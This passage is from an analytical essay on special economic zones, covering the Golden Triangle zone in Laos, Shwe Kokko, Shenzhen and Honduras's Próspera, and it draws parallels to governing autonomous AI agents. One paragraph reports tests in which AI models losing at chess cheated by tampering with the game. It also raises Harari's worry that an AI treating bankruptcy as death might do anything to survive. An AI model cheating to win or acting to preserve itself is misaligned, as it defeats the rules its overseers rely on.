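One proposed solution is to make the agent itself a legal person, so that victims have something to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement is what matters. In her abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she writes that the law has recognized non-human persons since Roman times, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act by itself and may have no human officeholder.

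Rajagopalan distinguishes agents that one firm both builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents for which nobody can identify either. She tests each group against five existing kinds of liability, including negligence and product liability. All five fail for the third group because there is no one to hold responsible. Legal personhood alone would let a court name the agent in a case, but the agent would have no representative or assets, and the court would have no means of stopping it. She would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and road haulage, where an operator must register, show that it can pay for damage and accept that the authorities may suspend it.

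Pearson quotes Rajagopalan's proposal to treat an unregistered agent, like a ship without a flag, as something "every compliant provider may refuse". The essay concedes that this would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Others could use stolen credentials, private hardware or hosting companies that ignore the rule. Rajagopalan answers that operating outside the law gets more expensive with every provider that complies.

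Shipping also shows that refusing unregistered agents would not stop firms from choosing a lenient register. Many shipowners register their ships in countries with lenient rules, known as flags of convenience, and trade all over the world. A rule against stateless ships doesn't affect them because their ships are registered. An agent from the $1,000 register would likewise have a valid registration, so Rajagopalan's approach deals with it only if providers and governments also check what that registration requires.

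### Harari's objection to Argentina's plan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected in the Financial Times to President Javier Milei's proposal that Argentina recognise companies run by AI. In *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian version of the column, Harari (2026) argues that such companies would be exceptionally good at using legal loopholes to cut costs, and that it would be hard to keep them from breaking the law outright. He reasons that human managers fear prison even more than bankruptcy, but prison would not deter an AI, and an AI that treated bankruptcy as death might do anything to avoid it. He cites tests by the research organisation Palisade Research in which AI models that were losing at chess often cheated by tampering with the game. The tests show that some models will break rules to win, though playing chess is very different from running a company.

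Harari also discusses Milei's praise for the Dutch East India Company, an early limited liability company that helped make Amsterdam rich. In 1619 the company burned down Jayakarta, now Jakarta, and built Batavia there as the capital of an empire that it ran for its shareholders. Harari fears that Argentina could become the new Batavia instead of the new Amsterdam. The example also suggests a different danger, that the country granting the legal status could benefit while people far away are harmed.

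Milei replied that prison is not the only deterrent, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. No one can jail an ordinary corporation either, but courts can fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. Milei argued that the same penalties would deter an AI agent that values its survival or resources, and that the agent might be more cautious than a person because it could calculate the consequences better. He added that people exploit loopholes too, and nobody abolishes corporations for that reason. Autonomous businesses may appear whether or not the law recognises them, he argued, and recognition would let the authorities monitor and punish them.

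The comparison with ordinary corporations is imperfect because prosecutors can jail a corporation's managers. Without human managers to jail, enforcement depends on financial penalties. Pearson says these work only if the agent persists long enough to suffer the loss, it values money, and the courts can take that money. Dissolving a company may achieve little if the same model, with the same instructions and data, can run a new one the next day.

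Penalties also deter a company less when it has few assets, which legal scholars call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an AI-run company could make $30,000 from a scheme with a 10 percent chance of causing $5 million of damage. If it had to pay in full, its expected loss would be $500,000, and it would reject the scheme. If it has only $50,000, its expected loss is $5,000, and the scheme looks profitable. An AI that calculates consequences precisely, as Milei imagines, would be more likely to notice this than a nervous human manager.

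Milei's point about recognition is stronger, since a government can supervise a registered company more easily than a program with no known owner. Qu and colleagues see a similar practical case for limited legal status, which would let courts fine an agent and freeze its funds. They warn that full personhood could become a liability shield, and they would also hold liable the people who enable or profit from an agent. Recognition also does nothing about agents whose operators don't register, or register in a more lenient country.

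Argentina's governing party has since moved towards Harari's position. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the party's senators, said in August that automated companies would need a responsible person, which the original bill had not required. The Next Web (2026) had reported in July that the draft already required a human representative to sign documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed. The two accounts may differ because someone who signs papers or launches a company isn't necessarily responsible for what it does later. Bullrich said "physical" people would be responsible, but also that a legal entity could fill the role on the board. If the final law allows that, an operator could appoint a shell company.

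## Who gains control of a zone?

A government that opens a zone must decide where to put it, which firms to admit and who will check on them. Each decision can be worth millions of dollars to a landowner or a tenant, so people with money at stake try to influence it. Political capture occurs when those who profit from a zone gain control of its rules or their enforcement. In the worst cases, the company that runs the zone effectively governs it.

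### What planners don't know and what officials want

Moberg (2014), in *The political economy of special economic zones*, asks which political arrangements would produce useful zones even if officials were poorly informed and mostly self-interested. She starts with the lack of information. Officials in the capital have to guess which sites and industries will be profitable, while the people who know the local suppliers, wages and roads are running businesses. Much of this knowledge comes from practice and would be hard to put in a report for a ministry.

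Planners often overestimate how advanced a zone's industries will be. Bangladesh aimed its zones at high-technology firms, and significant investment came only after it admitted garment makers. Shenzhen's first guidelines also called for high technology from foreign investors. Officials later relaxed this to "some technology", which better suited a place with plenty of cheap labour.

Moberg prefers private developers to choose the site, pay for the roads and buildings, and lose their own money if no tenants come. Failing that, she would leave these decisions to local governments, which know local conditions better and can copy each other's successes.

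Moberg also sees a problem in officials being able to sell zone status, since it is a privilege. Suppose the status saves a firm $1 million a year. A minister with sole control over admission might demand $600,000, and the firm would still gain $400,000. If 15 offices each have to approve the firm and each demands $80,000, the bribes come to $1.2 million and the firm stays out. Moberg accepts that a zone can survive moderate bribery, but she considers the arrangement unstable because a minister can't commit a successor to the same bribe.

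Public spending increases the temptation. If the government builds a $3 million road that saves the tenants $1 million, officials can ask the tenants for up to $1 million more, while taxpayers pay for the road.

Handing decisions to local officials solves only the knowledge problem, since they can take bribes too. They also need a personal stake in the zone's success. In a democracy, voters can create that stake by rewarding politicians for growth. China created it through promotions and tax revenue. A private developer already has a stake because it earns rent only if tenants come. On Moberg's account, zones aid growth when the people who make the decisions know the market and suffer from their own mistakes, but become a source of favours when distant officials spend public money and admit firms case by case.

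### How well the country cases fit

India fits the theory fairly well. Its central government chose the early sites, some of them in poor areas with little industry. *The Political Economy of Special Economic Zones* (Moberg 2018), a later article about lessons for the United States, gives the example of Falta, near Kolkata, which supplied only 1 percent of the zones' exports by 2000. A law that took effect in 2005 encouraged private developers and gave the states more say. By the end of 2010 the government had approved 580 zones, but only 112 were exporting, and many were being used for land speculation. Some of the zones that weren't exporting may have been unfinished.

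In China, local governments ran the zones and kept the tax revenue left after they had paid the central government an agreed share. Moberg thinks that this and the prospect of promotion gave officials much the same incentives as an election would. But rewards for local growth don't discourage officials from harming the rest of the country. The early zones suffered from land speculation and smuggling, and local officials in Hainan joined in the car racket of 1984.

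South Korea is harder to explain. Moberg cites a survey of cost-benefit studies in which the zones of South Korea, Malaysia, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and China were worth more than they cost, while those of the Philippines were not. South Korea was a centralised dictatorship when it opened its first zone in 1970, so its planners should have faced both of the problems Moberg describes. One could reply that the regime rewarded officials for exports, much as China rewarded them for growth, but the theory doesn't predict much if one can find a suitable reward after every success. Moberg also chose India and China to illustrate her argument, so they are a weak test of it.

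Her framework still helps identify who might want to control a zone and why, but it is less useful for predicting which countries will succeed.

### Three forms of capture

People can capture a zone by influencing where it is built and which firms it admits. As of 2005, most companies in India had to go through 15 authorities to enter a zone. In a survey Moberg cites, more than 60 percent of zone firms said they frequently made "irregular payments" to customs or zone authorities. The survey doesn't show whether the payments got unqualified firms admitted or only sped up the paperwork. Moberg also reports an allegation that the government used compulsory purchase to acquire land and sold it to private developers at artificially low prices.

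Single-factory zones make favouritism especially easy. In Moberg's example, an official who wants to enrich an uncle can declare the uncle's factory a zone. India had 1,210 single-factory zones in production by 1998, but still only seven ordinary zones in 2000. Some factories have good reasons to stay where they are, so these 1,210 zones were opportunities for favouritism but not necessarily favours.

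A second form of capture is control over the rules. Zhao Wei, a Chinese businessman, runs the Kings Romans Group, which leases the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in Laos. Asia News Network's *Laos’ Golden Triangle special economic zone tries to clean up its act* reports that he was also president of the zone's council. The main investor therefore led a body that was supposed to govern the investment. Vientiane Times' *PM calls for stronger regulation of Golden Triangle SEZ* reports that in August 2026, nineteen years after the zone's founding, the Lao prime minister was still asking officials to bring its concession agreement into line with national law.

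The remaining form leaves the rules unchanged but weakens their enforcement. Smugglers in Xiamen did this with secret bribes, but in Laos one payment was public. In December 2024 the Lao government honoured Zhao for giving 1.3 billion kip ($59,787) to the provincial police meant to oversee his zone, according to the US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025). The report also says that senior officials in the public security ministry reportedly took bribes to obstruct investigations there. Weak enforcement can suit a criminal better than a favourable law, because the government can still point to the strict law when foreigners complain.

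### The Golden Triangle concession

The zone lies on the Mekong, where Laos, Myanmar and Thailand meet. Kings Romans signed a 99-year lease with the Lao government in 2007, according to *Mekong Risk Monitor* (2025), which the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) published with Australian government funding. The zone covers 10,000 hectares, with 3,000 for commercial use and the rest mostly forest. Investment had reached about $10 billion by August 2026. Vientiane Times reported that Kings Romans supplied $3 billion of the first $5 billion or so.

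By 2026 companies had carried out only 60 percent of the activities specified in the contracts. That figure comes from an article by the newspaper's advertorial desk, which had little reason to make the zone look worse than it was.

Under Moberg's theory, this should have been one of the safer arrangements, because a private developer had put in most of the money and needed tenants who could pay. She also expects larger zones to be harder to abuse, because officials can't easily favor one company. But a single company held this entire zone, and its most profitable tenants were criminals.

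The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zhao's network in January 2018. *Treasury Sanctions the Zhao Wei Transnational Criminal Organization* (2018) links the network to distributing heroin and methamphetamine for groups that included the United Wa State Army, an armed group in Myanmar. It also accuses the network of permitting and promoting human trafficking and child prostitution. The Federal Register notice (2018) lists Kings Romans Group as another name for the criminal organisation.

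Sanctions of this kind freeze assets under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with the people listed. They matter less to a landlord whose customers come from China and pay in cash. When researchers from Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, visited the casino in 2023, they saw millions of dollars exchanged for chips in what looked like open money laundering. GI-TOC estimated that about 120,000 people lived in the zone by late 2024, so the sanctions had not closed it.

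By then online fraud had become a large business there. Workers in guarded buildings contact strangers by phone or internet and persuade them to send money, often for fake investments. Some of these workers are trafficking victims who were lured with false job offers and forced to take part. Lao police counted 306 call centres in the zone between 2022 and 2024, with about 16,000 workers, according to The Star's *Lao police arrest 1,460 suspects over call centre scams last year* (2025). GI-TOC cites an estimate that online scams in Laos bring in $10.9 billion a year, and says most of the operations were in this zone in August 2024. The estimate is rough, but a business with a tenth of that income could outbid garment factories for floor space.

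This shows a gap in Moberg's case for private developers. A developer that earns its income from rent has good reason to please its tenants, but if the tenants make their money by defrauding people in other countries, pleasing them means protecting them from the police.

### Who policed the zone

Laos claimed full sovereignty over the zone, but in practice it shared police powers with private guards. The US State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* describes unclear jurisdiction between government officials and locally hired security forces, and cites observers who believed that criminal organisations partly controlled and administered the zone. According to GI-TOC, security had traditionally been provided by a brigade of the United Wa State Army, an armed group from a neighbouring country.

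The police ministry reported having about 170 central-level officers in the zone, but the US State Department saw no noticeable effect on crime. The government then reportedly abolished their unit, leaving security to rotating provincial police and guards paid by the zone's businesses. In March 2024, Lao prosecutors announced that they would open an office in the zone, but officials had dropped the plan by the end of the year, citing unspecified "sensitivities".

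Officials also said they had no jurisdiction over trafficking cases that involved foreigners, particularly Chinese citizens. More than 60 percent of the zone's residents came from China or Myanmar, so this excluded most of the likely cases. Between September 2022 and December 2024 the government removed about 6,364 potential trafficking victims from the zone and formally recognised 25 of them as victims. It classed most workers who asked for help as parties to "labour disputes", so they couldn't get the services meant for victims.

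Kings Romans also did some of the ordinary work of a government. Laotian Times' *Golden Triangle SEZ Tax Revenue Plunges 49% in 2025* reports that tax officials planned to make the company transfer its identity card fees to the state budget in full. The Star's *Lao PM instructs Bokeo SEZ to use kip in financial dealings* (2023) reports that in 2023 a deputy prime minister ordered people in the zone to use the national currency, the kip. In 2026 the prime minister was still urging businesses to put their transactions through Lao banks.

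### What the police had achieved by late 2026

Zhao himself gave warning of the first big crackdown in August 2024, when he announced at a ceremony with the provincial governor that all illegal online activity had to end within two weeks. Many people left for Myanmar and Cambodia, while senior managers waited in Thailand or the Lao capital, Vientiane, until it was safe to return. GI-TOC estimates that Lao authorities arrested and repatriated about 900 people from the zone between August and December. By January 2025, significant numbers of Chinese nationals were reportedly coming back.

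Police figures from that month, reported in The Star's *Laos police dismantled 63 call centre gangs since 2022* (2025), show that police had dismantled 63 of the 306 fraud groups and another 46 had disbanded voluntarily. Police were working on 37 more, which left 160. In October 2025 the zone's management committee gave online gambling firms nine days to leave, and inspections followed in November, so operators again had time to move.

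Enforcement became much heavier in 2026. A raid in early April led to 742 detentions in the district that contains the zone, and police detained about 230 more people across the province in May, according to Laotian Times' *Bokeo Police Dismantle Call Center Gang Amid Nationwide Fraud Crackdown*. *Laos Cybercrime Crackdown Nets Over 6500 Scammers* (Kim, 2026) puts the national total at over 6,500 by September.

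The zone had also shrunk. *Golden Triangle SEZ Tax Office Reports Sharp Revenue Decline, Plans Modernization Drive* (2026), from the state news agency KPL, reports that 551 of the zone's 1,849 registered businesses had stopped operating. In August 2026 officials counted more than 10,000 registered workers and more than 10,000 other people there, together perhaps a sixth of the population that GI-TOC had estimated for late 2024. The new count may miss people who avoid registration. More than 400 government officials now worked in the zone. Srisuk (2026), in *Laos Cracksdown on Golden Triangle Scam Hubs*, saw clear signs of an economic revival by November.

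Some of the fraud turned up elsewhere. KPL's *Lao Police Arrest 135 Suspected Online Scammers in Boten Special Economic Zone* (2026) reports that police raided a trade centre in another Lao zone at the end of June and arrested 135 suspects. KPL's *Police Detain 49 Suspected Scam Center Operators in Vientiane Province* (2026) describes smaller groups in rented guesthouses and private homes. These suspects may never have worked in the Golden Triangle. Still, scammers don't need a zone if they can rent a house with a good internet connection, though a few dozen people in a guesthouse are easier to arrest than thousands behind private guards.

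Laos had therefore recovered some of its power to stop activity in the zone. GI-TOC attributes much of the change to pressure from China, whose citizens were prominent among the scammers and their targets. Laos had not yet shown that it could change the concession, which was still in force when the prime minister visited.

### Shwe Kokko, where the landlord had an army

Shwe Kokko, a town on Myanmar's border with Thailand, also became a centre of online fraud, but the central government had granted much less. Yatai International, a company led by the Chinese-born businessman She Zhijiang, began building there in 2017 with the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with Myanmar's army. Myanmar's investment commission approved only a $22.5 million project of 59 villas on about ten hectares, but the company advertised a $15 billion city. The civilian government opened an investigation in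 2020, but the army seized power in February 2021 and construction continued.

The militia, which now calls itself the Karen National Army, controlled the land and provided security. In Laos the operator needed officials to ignore its activities, whereas the operator in Shwe Kokko partnered with the local armed authority. Myanmar's generals also needed the militia's help against other armed groups, so they had a military reason to tolerate its businesses.

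Foreign governments did more than Myanmar's to restrain the people in charge. Thai police arrested She in 2022, and Thailand extradited him to China in November 2025. The US Treasury sanctioned the militia and its leader, Saw Chit Thu, in May 2025, and She and his companies that September. The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025) on Myanmar, which it calls Burma, recommends prosecuting military and other officials complicit in trafficking, but the generals would have to prosecute their own allies.

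The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people across Myanmar might be in scam operations against their will. A joint operation by several countries freed thousands in early 2025. Laos News' *Over 5,000 people trapped in scam centers near Thailand-Myanmar border* reports that in June 2026 a human rights group still counted more than 5,300 people stuck in scam centres near the Thai border, including centres outside Shwe Kokko.

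### Private zones that avoided this

Many zones have private operators without resembling the Golden Triangle. The Philippines licensed its first private zones in 1991 and had 76 by 2008, compared with seven public ones. Its government had earlier spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a public zone at Bataan, which investors avoided for years because it was too remote. In Honduras, private zones had displaced all but one public zone by 2011, and that one had 11 companies. Moberg also cites a 2008 World Bank Group study in which private zones had better economic, environmental and social records than public ones.

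Part of that advantage probably arises because private developers can pick the best sites and leave the remote ones to the government. But the Philippine arrangement also limits what a developer can control. A government agency, the Philippine Economic Zone Authority, approves developers and tenants and administers the tax breaks. The developer mainly rents out space and services, and a tenant who dislikes the terms can move to another zone. Kings Romans, by contrast, had a whole territory for 99 years and a leading role in governing it.

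Philippine zones have had fraud compounds too. A state-owned company manages the Clark freeport, and scammers still operated a compound there, but police were able to enter it in 2023 and brought out more than 1,000 people.

Competition between operators mainly protects tenants. If eight of ten operators refuse to house fraudsters, the fraudsters will rent from the other two, and their victims are no safer. Outsiders need a regulator that doesn't depend on the operator for money or staff. Dubai's financial centre partly separates the two roles. One body manages and promotes the centre, and another, the Dubai Financial Services Authority, regulates financial firms. In 2019 the regulator fined two companies in the private equity group Abraaj about $315 million, though only after the group had collapsed. Both bodies ultimately answer to Dubai's rulers, so the separation protects outsiders less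 when the government itself wants to keep a tenant.

### The same company in every role

The firm that runs an agent marketplace may also supply many of the agents, sell the tools that monitor them and help to draft the rules, much as a private corporate lawyer drafted most of Delaware's bill. Its interests would then resemble those of Kings Romans. If the firm takes 2 percent of every sale, it earns $1 million a year from an agent that makes $50 million by misleading people outside the market, and it would lose that income by removing the agent. It could protect the agent without bribing anyone, by setting the monitoring software to flag fewer cases. A regulator who relied on that software would then see no sign of a problem. One option, based on the Philippine model, is to let the firm run the marketplace while a separate body admits agents and checks them with its own tools. That body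 would need its own technical staff to interpret the records, or it would soon depend on the firm to explain them.

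## Do a zone's rules spread, stay separate or become hard to undo?

Over several decades, a government may adopt a zone's rules for the whole country and end the zone's privileges, keep the zone as a separate system, or find that it can't close the zone when it wants to. China opened Shenzhen in 1980 and by 2012 had phased out the low tax rate that helped draw foreign firms there. In Laos, the lease on the Golden Triangle zone has about 80 years left, and the government is still trying to bring the lease's terms into line with national law.

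### How China tried rules in Shenzhen and then adopted them

Chinese officials often let one place depart from the national rules, watched what happened, and changed the rules nationwide if they liked the result. They called this going "from point to surface". The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls it experimentation under hierarchy, because local officials ran the trials but the central leadership decided which ones to allow, copy or stop.

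Land reform followed this pattern. China's constitution forbade anyone to sell or lease land, but in December 1987 Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot for 50 years. In April 1988 the national legislature amended the constitution to allow such transfers, and cities across the country began to sell land-use rights. Employment law did too. Firms in Shenzhen hired workers on fixed-term contracts in the early 1980s, when state workers elsewhere normally had jobs for life. In 1986 the government made contracts the rule for new workers in state firms nationwide.

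The tax privileges lasted longer. Foreign firms in the special economic zones paid 15 percent on their profits, while the standard rate for Chinese firms was 33 percent. A single corporate tax law took effect on 1 January 2008 and set a rate of 25 percent for both. Firms that already had the 15 percent rate moved up on a fixed schedule, to 18 percent in 2008, then 20, 22, 24 and finally 25 percent in 2012. For a firm with a steady profit of 100 million yuan a year, phasing in the full rate instead of applying it at once cost the government 16 million yuan in tax over the first four years.

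China still has some special tax rates. High-technology firms pay 15 percent wherever they are, and since 2020 firms in favoured industries in Hainan have paid 15 percent too. But the central government chose these rates after 2008, and it can let them lapse.

Local trials seem to have mattered more to China's move to markets than the legal form of a zone. Tom W. Bell, a law professor who promotes special jurisdictions, gives zones much of the credit in Cato Unbound's *Make Governments Compete—for Us*. He says Hong Kong showed what free markets could do, the government allowed a few reforms next door in Shenzhen, and the reforms spread once they had succeeded. That may give zones too much credit, because household farming, one of the most important reforms of the period, spread from villages in Anhui province that had no zone status.

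Few governments other than China's have used a zone to rewrite their national law. The economist Lant Pritchett, who took part in the same exchange, doubts that other countries can repeat China's success, because he thinks zones have worked nowhere else in forty years. That is too strong, since the cost-benefit studies Moberg cites also favoured zones in South Korea and Malaysia.

China's leaders could spread or end a trial because they appointed the provincial officials and no private company held Shenzhen on a 99-year lease. They could have used the same power to end the reforms, as some senior officials wanted in the 1980s. The Communist Party's ability to steer Shenzhen did not mean the public could steer it.

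### Vietnam's zones and the provinces around them

Vietnam also opened its economy gradually under a ruling communist party. It now has nearly 600 zones, more than half of them established in the past decade. *The Role of Special Economic Zones in Shaping Viet Nam's Local Business* (2026), an Asian Development Bank working paper, examines how zones affected local firms and government between 2006 and 2020. It uses panel data, which cover the same units over several years.

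Governments don't place zones at random, so the study relies on instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a zone more likely but affects local business only through the zone. Suppose a government builds zones on disused army land. Provinces with more of this land will get more zones for a reason unrelated to their business prospects, so if they later grow faster, the zones are probably the cause. But if the army land tends to lie beside good roads, the estimated effect of the zones will wrongly include the effect of the roads.

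The study finds that wider zone coverage increased employment, revenues and the number of foreign-invested firms, but domestic private firms became fewer and earned less. Provincial governance also got worse: firms found it harder to get land, local government became less transparent, and informal charges (bribes) went up.

A province that loses domestic firms isn't necessarily poorer, since people may have closed small workshops to take better-paid jobs in foreign factories. The decline in governance is harder to explain as harmless. Officials may have reserved the best land for zones and left other firms to compete for the rest, which would also let officials charge more for permits. This fits Moberg's account of officials who trade in favours.

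On these measures, provinces with more zones became harder places for local firms to do business, the opposite of what we would expect if good rules spread outwards from zones. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that employment and output grew in villages near Chinese zones, though their study measured business activity and not the quality of government.

### Why weak states build more zones

African governments have set up zones under very different institutions, which allows a broader comparison. In *Fragmenting Commercial Governance*, Allen and Ge (2026) compiled data on more than 500 zones there and more than 100 laws that govern them. Most of the zones date from the past two decades. Of these laws, 84 percent exempt firms from tariffs, 80 percent give them a corporate income tax holiday, and 40 percent exempt them from parts of national labour law.

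Allen and Ge argue that a zone is a shortcut for a leader who wants investment but can't fix the country's courts and bureaucracy, often because officials and powerful families profit from the delays. They set this out in a model with a political leader, a zone agency and a firm. The leader decides how strongly the agency should favour business, and if the firm invests in the zone the leader gets:

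political payoff = investment − ½*δb*²

Here *b* is the agency's bias towards business and *δ* is how much the leader minds losing control. A more biased agency can cut business costs in the zone more easily, so it cuts more and the firm invests more. The agency can also achieve more where costs outside the zone are high, because there is more to cut. The leader's best choice of bias rises with the square of those outside costs, so if they double, the leader accepts an agency four times as biased on the model's scale. A leader whose courts and ministries already work well would give up control for little extra investment, and often does better with no zone.

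The data fit this prediction. When a country's rule-of-law score was one standard deviation lower, it tended to have about 26 to 46 percent more zones, depending on which other factors the analysis included. Countries with a weak rule of law were also more likely to give private businesspeople a role in governing zones. In Nigeria, for example, the private sector must hold a majority of the zone authority's leadership, and that authority banned strikes at firms in zones for their first ten years, without a vote in the legislature. South Africa's zone agency, by contrast, can only advise a minister.

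### Do zones take the pressure off?

Allen and Ge suggest that zones may weaken a leader's reasons to reform the rest of the country. Suppose slow customs and bribes cost an exporter $2 million a year, which gives it good reason to campaign for honest customs. Once it moves into a zone where goods clear quickly, it loses that reason. It may even prefer that nothing change, because its competitors outside still lose $2 million a year.

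When Uganda's parliament discussed industrial parks in 2018, for example, one member complained that ministries were taking money from foreign investors and driving them away. Another objected that the board in charge of the parks consisted of "old retired civil servants". The reform raised the private sector's share of the board from 33 to 70 percent, and foreign investors, mostly Chinese, later developed and ran several new parks. The change let investors in the parks bypass the ministries but didn't help Ugandan shopkeepers who had to deal with the same officials.

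Still, the evidence from Africa doesn't establish that zones delay reform. The model treats conditions outside the zone as fixed, so its leader cannot choose to improve them. Zones and a weak rule of law are correlated, but this could be because weak states build zones, because zones let leaders neglect the courts, or because leaders who are gathering power both build zones and neglect the courts. Uganda's government might have left its ministries unreformed even without the parks.

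China is a counterexample, since its leaders opened zones and then changed the law for everyone. Zones probably relieve pressure for wider reform where a leader wants investment without it, and the Vietnamese results suggest that they can leave firms outside them worse off. We would need to compare later reforms in similar countries with and without zones to know how often zones relieve that pressure.

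Allen and Ge also found that countries with a weak rule of law did not systematically write stronger property protections into their zone laws. African leaders usually reassure investors by signing investment treaties instead. A later government can repeal a zone law much more easily than it can escape a treaty. Honduras, for example, repealed its zone law but still faced an investor's claim under a trade treaty.

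### How Honduras got its self-governing zones

Honduras had ordinary export zones from 1976. In 2011 its Congress amended the constitution to allow regions with their own laws and administration, an idea promoted by the American economist Paul Romer. Citizens filed more than 50 legal challenges, according to *Honduras* (2026), a history by Tercera Información, an activist news site that opposes the zones. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the scheme down, ruling that it violated national sovereignty and the country's form of government.

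In December, Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, all of whom had opposed the scheme. Juan Orlando Hernández, who then led Congress, later became president, and an American court sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking. In January 2013 Congress approved a new constitutional amendment, and later that year it passed a law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. With its new judges, the court upheld the ZEDEs in 2014.

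A ZEDE could set its own policies and regulations and have its own courts and taxes. A committee appointed by the president supervised the zones. According to Tercera Información, the committee was made up of Hernández's trusted allies. The best-known ZEDE is Próspera, which Honduras approved in December 2017 on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its promoter is the American company Honduras Próspera, whose backers include venture capital funds led by Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

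Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the main filing in its case against Honduras, says the company planned to earn income by developing and selling land and by charging a fee for governing the zone, which it calls "governance-as-a-service". A related company ran the arbitration centre that handled contract disputes in Próspera by default. The group was therefore landlord, public services contractor and default arbitration provider, somewhat like Kings Romans in Laos, although nobody has accused Próspera of sheltering organised crime on that scale.

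The company says it raised more than $166 million, created thousands of jobs and brought running water and English classes to the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock. These claims come from a party to a lawsuit, and the benefits don't settle whether the zone was legal. Even some natural allies had doubts about the zones. Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras* reports that the country's bar association, its main business lobby and a politician from the party that had created the zones all considered them "legal, but not constitutional".

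### The repeal that didn't close the zone

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the ZEDEs. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law and voted to remove the zones from the constitution. A constitutional change needs approval from a second session of Congress, and according to Deloitte's *Legal Alert* (2024), that session closed on 31 October 2023 without approving it. The constitution therefore still provided for the zones after the law governing them had been repealed.

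Honduras Próspera kept operating, and in October 2022 it declared that a 50-year guarantee protected its investments (Próspera, 2022). Soon afterwards it took Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body where panels of arbitrators hear investors' claims against governments. The initial claim was close to $10.8 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual economic output.

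Castro's government tried two ways out. In early 2024, Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) reported that Honduras was leaving ICSID. But leaving doesn't end cases that investors have already filed, so this one continued. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole ZEDE framework had been unconstitutional from the start. Honduras Próspera says the government had packed the court, and that no earlier Honduran ruling had retroactively invalidated investments in this way. Opponents could reply that Congress had packed the court first, in 2012. Each side got the constitutional ruling it wanted after the court's membership changed.

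In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. Honduras then asked them to decide its other objections before the rest of the case. These included claims that Próspera's founders had not set up the zone as the ZEDE law required, and that the dispute affected Honduras's essential security. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March, the arbitrators refused because they thought the objections were too closely tied to the facts of the case, and that separate phases would prolong a dispute already three years old.

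The company has also reduced its demand. Since October 2025 it has asked for either $1.63 billion or the restoration of its rights with payment for its losses so far. Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026), a legal news report, also uses the $1.6 billion figure, but IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still put the dispute at $10.8 billion in April. The filing gives $10.6 billion only as an estimate of what the company's business plan would have been worth.

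### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, became president in January 2026. He signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March to reassure investors, and *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026) reports that membership took effect on 16 August. His government did not restore the ZEDE law, and in September *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones as still legally void.

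Próspera nevertheless kept appointing officials. That month it swore in a "civil prosecutor", Alberto Hernández Franks. According to Lopez (2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*), the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, at first considered talks. Instead he filed a criminal complaint accusing Hernández Franks and another man, Jorge Colindres, of treason and usurping public functions. Quintero (2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*) reports that Aspra relied on the Supreme Court's ruling, under which no appointment in a ZEDE is valid. A day after he announced the complaint, Próspera proposed a round table with the attorney general and other institutions (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*).

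The arbitrators had not yet decided the case. They planned to visit Roatán and the mainland port of La Ceiba in October to inspect what the company had built. More than four years after the repeal, a zone with no valid basis in Honduran law was still open, and its promoter had a pending claim for up to $1.63 billion.

Honduras could see what was happening in Próspera and could change its own law, but it had not managed to stop the zone from operating. Part of the reason was domestic. Castro couldn't get the constitutional change through Congress, and even Honduras Próspera says her government never forced the zone to close. The guarantees made closure more expensive, but we can't tell how far they explain the government's restraint.

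### How a promise of stability becomes a lock

A stability guarantee is a government's promise that later changes in the law won't apply to a particular investor for a set period. Honduras Próspera relies on several promises of this kind, which reinforce each other:

- The ZEDE law itself provided that, if Congress repealed it, investors would keep their rights for at least ten years.
- An investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait promised 50 years of stability for the ZEDE rules.
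- A trade agreement with the United States promises American investors treatment no worse than Honduras gives investors from other countries, which is called a most-favoured-nation clause. The company argues that it is therefore entitled to the Kuwaitis' 50 years.
- In March 2021 the company signed its own stability agreement with Honduras. The parties amended it on 18 November, ten days before the election that Castro won.

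Each promise is harder to withdraw than an ordinary statute. A new Congress can repeal a law on its own, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract or a treaty, and an arbitrator abroad decides whether Honduras has broken one. The arbitrators haven't yet ruled on whether the American company can rely on the Kuwaiti guarantee. If it can, Honduras extended a 50-year promise to American investors through a treaty with a country that had nothing to do with Próspera.

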